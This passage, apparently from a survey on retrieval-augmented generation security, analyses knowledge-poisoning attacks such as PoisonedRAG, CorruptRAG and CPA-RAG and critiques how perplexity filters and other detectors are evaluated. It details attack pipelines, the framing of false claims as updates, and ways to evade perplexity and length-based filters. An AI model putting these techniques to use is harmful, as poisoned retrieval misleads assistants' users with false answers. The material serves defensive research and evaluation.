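The second row shows the white-box version, in which HotFlip replaces the words of the question. This took about 26 seconds per passage and changed no more answers than pasting the question did. The passages in the last two rows filled nearly all the retrieved places but contained no answer for the model to repeat. The false text alone still changed 69% of answers on Natural Questions.

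These success rates depend on a setup that favors the attacker. The retriever returned five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so nearly all the passages given to the model were poisoned (96% on Natural Questions). When the retriever returned 50 passages instead, success on HotpotQA fell to 41%.

### How perplexity filters did

Zou and colleagues report that perplexity could not separate their passages from clean text without flagging a large share of the clean text. However, the model they name for computing perplexity, cl100k_base, is a tokenizer. It splits text into tokens but assigns them no probabilities, so the test can't have worked as described.

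Later tests used real language models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared perplexity filters with their own method, RAGForensics, in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For each attack and question set, they took 50 questions on which the attack had succeeded, so the attack success rate without a filter was 100% by design. They used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of 1,000 random passages from each collection, then set one threshold above all of the scores and another above 90% of them.

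The higher threshold caught none of the black-box PoisonedRAG passages on any question set. The lower one gave these results:

| Question set | PoisonedRAG version | Attack success with the filter | Clean passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Black-box | 98% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | White-box | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 64% | 18% |
| HotpotQA | White-box | 6% | 80% |
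| MS MARCO | Black-box | 62% | 8% |
| MS MARCO | White-box | 0% | 72% |

On Natural Questions, the filter was ineffective even against passages with HotFlip tokens. Its threshold was evidently very lenient there. It should have flagged about 10% of clean passages, but it flagged none of the clean passages the retriever returned. Kim and colleagues' GPT-2 filter removed almost all HotFlip passages on the same question set, though those passages each contained 30 optimized tokens.

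The filter's success against the white-box version on the other two sets means little, because it also flagged most of the clean passages. These rates are hard to explain. The same threshold should flag similar shares of clean text whichever attack is used, but on HotpotQA the share rose from 18% to 80%. The higher threshold also reportedly flagged more clean passages there (86%) than the lower one, which is impossible if both were applied to the same passages.

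The black-box results on HotpotQA and MS MARCO are more plausible. The filter caught 54% and 44% of the poisoned passages, which is better than chance, possibly because PoisonedRAG's passages are only a few dozen words long and short texts tend to have higher perplexity. Even so, the attack succeeded on more than 60% of the questions, since one or two passages that get past the filter can be enough to change an answer.

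### Why the text can be more probable than honest text

A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns high probability, and a perplexity filter measures how probable the words are under a scoring model. Suppose three words would make sense at each point in a text, and the scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| How the writer chooses | Perplexity |
|---|---|
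| Always the most likely word | 1.7 |
| Each word as often as its probability suggests | 2.5 |
| All three words equally often | 3.8 |

All three writers produce sensible text. A language model's word choices fall somewhere between the first two rows, at least when the writing and scoring models were trained on similar text. A person reporting particular events must use the names and details those events require, and so often picks words to which the scoring model assigns low probability.

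These passages probably have even lower perplexity because each one makes a single point in complete sentences, and a pasted question introduces words that the answer then repeats. Clean passages in the same collection may have higher perplexity, since they can be forum posts or extracts that begin mid-sentence.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* measured the difference on three question sets. Its attack, DEJA, makes the assistant give an evasive answer instead of a false one. In one example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The poisoned document cites conflicting records found by an invented archive body. The assistant mentions the correct lake but also lists two others and advises consulting several sources.

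A DEJA document also starts with the question. A language model then writes a passage on the subject and a reason for doubt. It revises the reason over several rounds, guided by a second model's ratings of how useful the resulting answers are. The search has no fluency term because the writing model already produces fluent text. With Contriever as the retriever and Llama-2-7B as the answering model, a single document made the answer evasive for 85% to 98% of questions, depending on the question set.

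The perplexity test compared 236 to 275 of these documents per set with almost 500 clean passages, again using Llama-2-7B.

| Question set | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, poisoned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (finance) | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

Comparing mean perplexities can be misleading. On Natural Questions, the clean passages had a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few very improbable ones must have pulled up their average. The filter's AUROC there was little better than chance. On HotpotQA, the means are nearly equal, but the filter ranked the documents fairly well. This fits the RAGForensics comparison, where the filter also did better than chance on HotpotQA and failed on Natural Questions.

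On the financial texts, a random clean passage had higher perplexity than a random poisoned one in about 80% of pairs, so a filter that flags high-perplexity text would mostly remove clean passages.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, found the same reversal with GPT-2. They tried to change the opinion expressed in answers to controversial questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. PoisonedRAG's passages had abnormally low perplexity compared with the clean documents, and so did model-written disinformation without the pasted question. Their own attack adds a short optimized phrase to existing documents, and the perplexity of the altered documents stayed close to normal. They show these results as plots and don't report a threshold or error rates.

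Other simple checks did catch PoisonedRAG in this study. Keywords made up 18.4% of the text in its passages, compared with 4.4% of the text in clean documents. At one setting, a search-engine-style spam detector flagged 88.8% of its passages and 2.0% of clean documents. The pasted question explains most of this, as the detector flagged only 4.7% of the disinformation texts.

### Flagging text that is too probable

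If poisoned passages can have unusually low perplexity, a defender could flag low perplexity as well as high. Chen and colleagues suggest that perplexity analysis could work against PoisonedRAG for this reason. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* argues against flagging low perplexity instead of high, because that would remove the most reliable legitimate passages. The paper doesn't test this, but its AUROC figures allow a rough estimate.

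They imply that the average DEJA document had higher perplexity than 55% of clean passages on Natural Questions, 76% on HotpotQA and 20% on the financial set. A filter that flagged the most probable 2.5% and the least probable 2.5% of clean text would probably miss most of these documents on all three sets, because they lie well inside both limits.

A defender could raise the lower limit on perplexity, but on the financial set, a limit that caught about half of the poisoned documents would also flag very roughly 20% of clean passages. On the other two sets, a filter that flags low perplexity would rank documents worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.452 and 0.240. The defender would therefore need to know in advance which direction the attack will shift perplexity, which depends on both the collection and the attacker.

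The poisoned documents had very similar scores, with a standard deviation of about 2 on the two sets where the paper reports it. A filter could flag only documents that score in the range where the poisoned ones cluster, roughly 8 to 16. But much legitimate text may also fall in that range, and the range would shift if the attacker used a different model or asked for a different style.

A lower limit on perplexity would also penalize honest authors who write with a language model. If a company's staff draft its help pages with an assistant, those pages have low perplexity for the same reason as PoisonedRAG's passages, and the filter would flag them along with licence terms and forms. In an assistant's memory, where a model writes most of the entries, low perplexity would be normal.

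Evading a two-sided filter would be easy. An attacker can generate 20 drafts, score them with a public model and keep one whose perplexity is close to the average for the collection. They can also ask the language model to include more names and dates, which are harder to predict, or insert the false claim into a real document.

*CPA-RAG* treats lower perplexity than earlier attacks as a sign of better concealment. Lower perplexity improves concealment only against filters that flag improbable text, but few published filters flag anything else.

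### One passage framed as an update

An attacker who plants only one passage leaves no cluster of similar passages for a filter to detect, but that passage has to outweigh the legitimate ones retrieved with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, limited the attacker to one passage per question. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG then changed only 52% to 69% of the answers four GPT models gave on Natural Questions. The retriever returned the passage for 99% of questions, so most failures occurred because the model followed the legitimate passages instead.

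Their attack, CorruptRAG, adds a false explanation for why other passages contradict the poisoned one. After the question, the poisoned passage claims that the correct answer, found in many outdated texts, is wrong and that the latest data confirm the false one. A model that tends to favor recent information may then disregard every honest passage. The attack changed 89% to 97% of answers on Natural Questions, and its success rate was similar when the retriever returned 30 passages instead of five. The attacker must know the correct answer but doesn't need access to the retriever's weights.

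This version uses a fixed template with awkward grammar, so a defender who knew the wording could search for it. A second version has a language model rewrite the template as a natural statement of about 30 words, and checks that the statement still produces the false answer. The second version changed 85% to 95% of answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that uses a language model to find malicious text, but they did not test a perplexity filter. The detector caught 95% of passages that openly instructed the answering model to give a certain answer, and flagged 1% of clean ones. In the CorruptRAG tests, it did worse than guessing, catching 10% of the poisoned passages and flagging 20% of the clean ones.

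A genuine correction has the same form as a CorruptRAG passage. For example, a notice that a drug's recommended dose has changed also gives the old dose, describes it as outdated and gives a new one. Operators connect assistants to document collections partly to get such updates, so a filter that removed them would make the collections much less useful.

### Natural text without the pasted question

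CorruptRAG still begins with the target question, which a check for repeated keywords might catch. CPA-RAG removes this trace by having several language models write and rewrite each passage:

1. A randomly chosen model writes a passage that supports the false answer, using one of several prompts.
2. A test model answers the question from this passage alone. The attacker keeps the passage if the answer contains the false claim and omits the true one.
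3. Another randomly chosen model rewrites the passage.
4. Several public encoders measure its similarity to the question, and the test model answers again.
5. The attacker keeps the new version if its average similarity is high enough and the answer is still false. The rewriting then continues for a fixed number of rounds.

The encoders only score finished text, so this process needs no gradients. The attacker also doesn't need the target system's encoder if the public encoders rank text similarly.

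The attack changed an average of 89% of answers across three question sets and eight answering models. On Natural Questions, it changed 92% of answers when the retriever returned five passages and 81% when it returned ten. It also changed 91% to 97% of answers in private test workspaces on commercial platforms, including Alibaba's Bailian.

The paper also tested a perplexity filter, duplicate removal, question rewording and retrieval of more passages as a combined defence. With all four in place, white-box PoisonedRAG changed under 10% of answers on average, and the black-box version changed under 70%. CPA-RAG did 14.5 percentage points better than the black-box attacks it was compared with. Because the defences ran together, these averages don't show how much the perplexity filter contributed. The low figure for white-box PoisonedRAG fits the evidence that perplexity filters catch HotFlip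 tokens at a reasonable threshold.

### True and false versions of the same text

A false claim can raise perplexity slightly if the scoring model has learned the correct fact. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, each with probability 0.1, which gives a perplexity of 10. If a false name with probability 0.0001 replaces one token, the perplexity rises to 11.5. A true name that was rare in the model's training data has the same effect, as does true news from after the model's training. The increase is also small compared with the ordinary variation between passages.

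Replacing one name in a passage would usually change its embedding only a little, so the false version should appear in about the same results as the true one, and its retrieval count would look normal. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 questions they had not targeted, and the retriever returned a black-box PoisonedRAG passage for only 0.3% of them.

Perplexity, embedding position and retrieval frequency describe a text's form or its relation to other texts. A false claim need not change any of them much when a language model writes a relevant passage in ordinary prose. A question pasted into the passage or a group of near-identical passages can still reveal an attack, but CPA-RAG works without pasting the question, and CorruptRAG works without a group of passages.

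RAGForensics does better because it checks what each passage claims. It can start only after a user reports a wrong answer. A language model then reads each retrieved passage and judges whether it supports that answer. In the main tests, the method missed at most 3.2% of poisoned passages and flagged at most 2.7% of clean ones.

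## How test sets and metrics distort reported detection rates

Researchers often test defences on PoisonedRAG's black-box passages, which begin with the target question. A filter can do well on these passages just by detecting the repeated question, but it may then miss the same false text when the question is removed. Kumar and Sahaym measured how much published filters depend on the repeated question and on differences in length between poisoned and clean text.

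### Two measures of a poison set

They describe a set of poisoned passages with two numbers, which anyone can calculate without running a filter:

- **Containment** is the share of poisoned passages that include their target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
- **Length overlap** is the share of poisoned passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for clean text.

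Suppose the middle 90% of clean passages have between 60 and 150 words. If four poisoned passages have 40, 45, 70 and 90 words, two of them fall in that range, so the length overlap is 0.5.

| Corpus | Containment | Length overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medical abstracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Financial reports | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Legal contracts | 1.00 | 0.00 |

When containment is near 1 or length overlap is near 0, a crude detector may be enough. On Natural Questions, a detector that only looked for the question in each passage caught every PoisonedRAG passage and flagged 2.5% of clean ones. On the medical abstracts, a detector that only counted words caught every poisoned passage and flagged no clean ones. A sophisticated filter that catches every poisoned passage in such a test may be detecting only the question text or the passage length.

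Containment can also differ between two tests of the same attack. Zou and colleagues' code adds the question when it runs, but their released archive stores only the false text. Two teams could both reasonably say they tested against PoisonedRAG, even if one ran the code and got a containment of 1 and the other loaded passages straight from the archive and got 0.

### Deleting the question

For their main experiment, Kumar and Sahaym used Zou and colleagues' own passages for Natural Questions, five per question. They tested each filter on the passages as the attack inserts them, then deleted the question from each passage and tested again. The corpus had 24,295 documents, and the retriever returned ten passages for each of 40 test questions.

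In this setup, deleting the question only slightly reduced the share of poisoned passages that reached the top ten for their question, from 99% to 93%. The table shows the filters' results at their own thresholds. TrustRAG and RAGDefender look for groups of similar passages among those retrieved.

| Filter | With question: missed | With question: clean flagged | Without question: missed | Without question: clean flagged |
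|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 93.0% | 16.4% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Question detector | 0.0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

RAGuard's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758. Its similarity test probably explains much of the drop, because a passage that opens with the question is unusually close to the query. This version of RAGuard took its thresholds from clean retrieved passages. It therefore avoids the flaw in the published description, where a threshold based on random passages would remove nearly every result.

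The experiment doesn't prove that including the question in poisoned passages inflated RAGuard's original results. Cheng and colleagues focused on the white-box attack, in which HotFlip replaces the words of the question, and Kumar and Sahaym found no released code that would show how Cheng's team built its passages. Even with the question in place, the re-implementation missed 19.1% of poisoned passages on Natural Questions, compared with 3.8% for the original.

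TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because the five passages for each question still resemble one another after the deletion. This similarity also results from how Zou and colleagues built the attack.

A high removal rate can hide the fact that a filter has left the model with no passages to answer from. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the five passages that Contriever ranked highest for each of 100 questions. When the poisoned passages included the question, all five were poisoned for 86 questions. The filter removed 99% of the poisoned passages but left the answering model with no passages for 84 questions.

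Omitting the question cut the average number of poisoned passages in Contriever's top five from 4.8 to 2.4. The omission can therefore weaken the attack much more than the 93% figure indicates, especially in a large corpus.

### How a fair AUROC can hide a useless threshold

Kumar and Sahaym also tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter with its threshold set to flag 1% of clean passages.

| Poisoned passages | AUROC | Missed at the set threshold | Missed at 5% false positives |
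|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with question | 0.773 | 100% | 80.9% |
| Natural Questions, without question | 0.729 | 100% | 86.6% |
| Medical, made from templates | 0.993 | 6.2% | 4.6% |

On the first set, a random poisoned passage had higher perplexity than a random clean one in about 77% of pairs, yet the filter caught none. An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose ten clean passages have perplexities of 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 33, 36, 80 and 150, and the filter flags anything above 100. It flags one clean passage in ten. Now compare two sets of five poisoned passages:

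| Poisoned perplexities | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 38, 40, 42, 45, 50 | 0.80 | 5 of 5 |
| 15, 200, 220, 250, 300 | 0.80 | 1 of 5 |

Each of the five adversarial passages in the first set scores above eight of the ten clean ones, so the adversarial passage scores higher in 40 of the 50 pairs. In the second set, four adversarial passages score above all ten clean ones and the fifth scores below them all, which also gives 40 of 50. Both sets have an AUROC of 0.8, but only the second has adversarial passages above the threshold.

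The first set resembles model-written text in a collection where a few clean passages have very high perplexity. The threshold falls among their scores, and the poisoned passages score below it. Lowering the threshold to 37 would catch all five poisoned passages but would also flag a second clean one. The trade-off was worse in the real test, where allowing 5% false positives still left 81% of the poisoned passages undetected.

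The filter probably did well on the medical corpus because Kumar and Sahaym made their passages by filling in fixed templates, whereas Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write theirs. The medical passages were also much shorter than the clean abstracts, and short texts tend to have higher perplexity. But the same filter missed 55% of template passages among the legal contracts and 100% among the financial reports.

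### Padding passages to normal length

Most of the poisoned medical passages had between 37 and 50 words. To find out whether filters were relying on this, Kumar and Sahaym padded the passages to the length of clean ones. Any padding changes more than the length, so they compared three kinds of filler:

- **Real prose** consists of sentences from clean documents. It adds both length and fluent text.
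- **Shuffled words** come from the same sentences in random order. This filler keeps the length and vocabulary but isn't fluent.
- **Invented words** keep only the length.

The table shows the share of poisoned passages that each filter missed. The paper's own trained detector is a neural network that uses length, overlap with the question and other features.

| Filter | No padding | Real prose | Shuffled words | Invented words |
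|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 6.2% | 36.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RAGuard | 0.0% | 51.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRS | 70.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 78.1% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| Trained detector | 0.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

The perplexity filter responded to the average perplexity of the padded passages, not their length. Fluent prose lowered that average, while shuffled words raised it and made passages of the same length easier to catch. The real-prose column alone could not have ruled out length as the cause. Kumar and Sahaym led an earlier draft of the paper with the filter's failure on padded text, but withdrew that claim after testing shuffled filler.

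The real-prose result is still a problem for anyone using a perplexity filter. An attacker can add ordinary sentences too, and 84% of the passages padded this way still reached the top ten.

The trained detector failed with every filler, which suggests that length was the cause. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without the length feature, its miss rate on passages with shuffled filler fell from 98.8% to 2.6%. The original network had learned to associate short passages with poisoning, so it counted normal length as evidence that a passage was clean. It still ranked most poisoned passages above clean ones, but nearly all the poisoned passages scored below the threshold. A set of decision trees with the same features missed none of the padded passages, so the features were sufficient to detect them.

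TrustRAG's failure is harder to interpret because its filter depends on similarity among the passages. If the five passages for a question were each padded with different text, the padding also made them less alike.

The cue that matters most to the trained detector depends on the corpus. Deleting the question raised the detector's miss rate by 0.9 percentage points on the medical abstracts and 42.1 points on the financial reports. Padding raised it by 98.3 points on the medical abstracts and 1.4 points on the financial reports. A test with only one of these changes could make the detector look robust or useless, depending on the corpus.

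With both changes on the medical abstracts, the trained detector missed every poisoned passage, and its ranking was no better than chance. But only 18% of the poisoned passages still reached the top ten. Evading the detector only matters if the passage is still retrieved, so a test of an edited attack must measure retrieval again.

### How many passages the attacker plants

Which filter looks best can also depend on the number of poisoned passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a detector based on gaps between the similarity scores of the five retrieved passages, with its threshold set on 500 clean queries to target 1% false positives.

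On HotpotQA, the detector caught 59 of the 60 attacks that had worked with one poisoned passage per question, but none of the 96 that had worked with five. Its AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46 because the poisoned passages filled every result list, leaving no clean passages to compare them with. Even when Dahal and Xiong loosened the threshold to allow 20% false positives, none of their six detectors caught more than four of the 96.

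Filters such as TrustRAG's first stage need several similar passages to form a group, so they do better on a test with five passages per question than on a test with only one, which favours detectors that look for gaps.

### What counts as a successful attack

Many studies count an attack as successful if the attacker's false answer appears anywhere in the output, even if the output mentions that answer to reject it. Dahal and Xiong compared this measure with a language model's judgments of whether each output endorsed the false answer.

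With one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, TrustRAG's full defence reduced the number of outputs that the judge found to endorse the false answer from 35 to 11 out of 100. Counting outputs that contained the false answer missed this effect, because there were 60 with or without the defence. On Natural Questions, the two measures ranked TrustRAG differently against KeywordAgg, a method that answers from each passage separately and combines the keywords. The false answer appeared in 46 outputs with TrustRAG and 42 with KeywordAgg, but the judge found endorsement in seven outputs with TrustRAG and 20 with KeywordAgg.

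The judge agreed with human reviewers on only 64 of 95 outputs, though most of the disagreements were cases it had marked as uncertain. When it gave a definite verdict, it agreed on 64 of 69. Searching for the false answer is also clearly biased, since the string appeared in 17 of 100 HotpotQA outputs even when Dahal and Xiong had not poisoned anything.

### What 21 evaluations reported

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoning. In eight, they could verify that the poisoned passages contained the target question. In five others, the passages did not contain the question but had a different giveaway, such as repeated text or unusual length. In two, the passages had neither, and Kumar and Sahaym could not classify the remaining six from the published information.

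In one of the five, every clean passage had exactly 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so word count alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.999.

By their count, 12 of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence would use, but their table has a plain "no" for only ten. The other two are probably RobustRAG, which doesn't flag individual passages, and DRS, which gave only an intended rate. Three evaluations tested passages without the question but reported only attack success, a measure on which a filter that removed every passage could look excellent.

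Even a published false-positive rate can be hard to compare with others. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes passages receiving an unusually large share of the answering model's attention. At the paper's chosen threshold, the false-positive rate ranged from 9% to 36%. This seems to be the share of clean result lists that lost a passage. The filter could remove at most one passage from a list of ten, so a 36% rate would mean it removed 3.6% of clean passages.

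The comparison puts perplexity filtering at a disadvantage. The baseline had no threshold and removed the highest-perplexity passage from every list. Each poisoned passage also contained the PoisonedRAG text twice, and repetition lowers perplexity. On multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 31.6% of the time with this baseline and 30.0% with no defence.

### Limits of the Kumar and Sahaym study

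The deletion experiment is the strongest part of the study because only the question changed. The two measures are less reliable for predicting how well a particular filter will do. They were wrong in 40 of the 90 combinations of corpus, attack and filter, which is little better than guessing. Kumar and Sahaym claim only that the measures predict which corpora will produce near-perfect results, and they tested just four corpora.

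Containment was 1.00 in all four test sets, so it can't explain differences between them. Length overlap is also uninformative for the legal contracts, because they were cut into chunks of exactly 150 words. The measures are useful for spotting tests that may be too easy, but there is little evidence that they can do more.

In the study, only one of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack used text from the attack's designers, and the rest used templates. The study also had one main encoder and small corpora of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. The perplexity filter's threshold came from at most 200 clean passages, so the 99th percentile was roughly the second-highest score.

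Most of the filters were re-implementations, which can contain mistakes. An earlier version of the DRS test used 199 clean documents to estimate variation in 384 dimensions, and it flagged 94.5% of clean medical passages. With a larger sample and a corrected procedure, the rate fell to 3.5%.

### What a sound test reports

A useful test of a statistical filter should report at least four things:

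- **The threshold.** This includes how many clean texts the researchers used to set it and where those texts came from. They should fix it before they see any poisoned passages.
- **Both error rates at that threshold.** The report should say whether each rate counts passages, result lists or queries. Comparisons between filters should use the same false-positive rate.
- **How the poison was made.** Readers need the containment, the lengths, the number of passages per question and the method of writing them. The researchers should also remove the obvious cues one at a time and test again.
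- **An adaptive attack.** The edited passages must still reach the results and still make the false claim.

Small test sets also leave detection rates uncertain. A filter that catches all 60 independent poisoned passages in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. Five passages written for one question are not independent, so they provide less evidence than five written for different questions.

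Kumar and Sahaym ran one adaptive attack against their own trained detector. They took genuine passages, changed the key fact and matched the length of clean text. They then swapped words, querying the detector up to 500 times per passage to check whether it let the passage through. The detector's miss rate rose from 3.0% to 97.7%, and 87% of the poisoned passages still appeared in the results.

RAGuard's miss rate on the same passages rose from 16.2% to 89.7%. The paper describes the starting passages as lacking the question, but 16.2% is much closer to RAGuard's earlier result with the question (19.1%) than without it (76.3%). If that description is wrong, most of RAGuard's increase came from removing the question.

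Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter by optimizing passages to spread the model's attention more evenly. The attack succeeded on 22% of questions on average, and on up to 35%. With only 20 questions per data set, 35% is consistent with a true rate from about 18% to 57%. The researchers also favoured questions on which the original attack had worked, so these figures are not directly comparable with their main results. The slowest version took about five hours per question, but attacks usually get faster once other researchers work on them, as happened with HotFlip.
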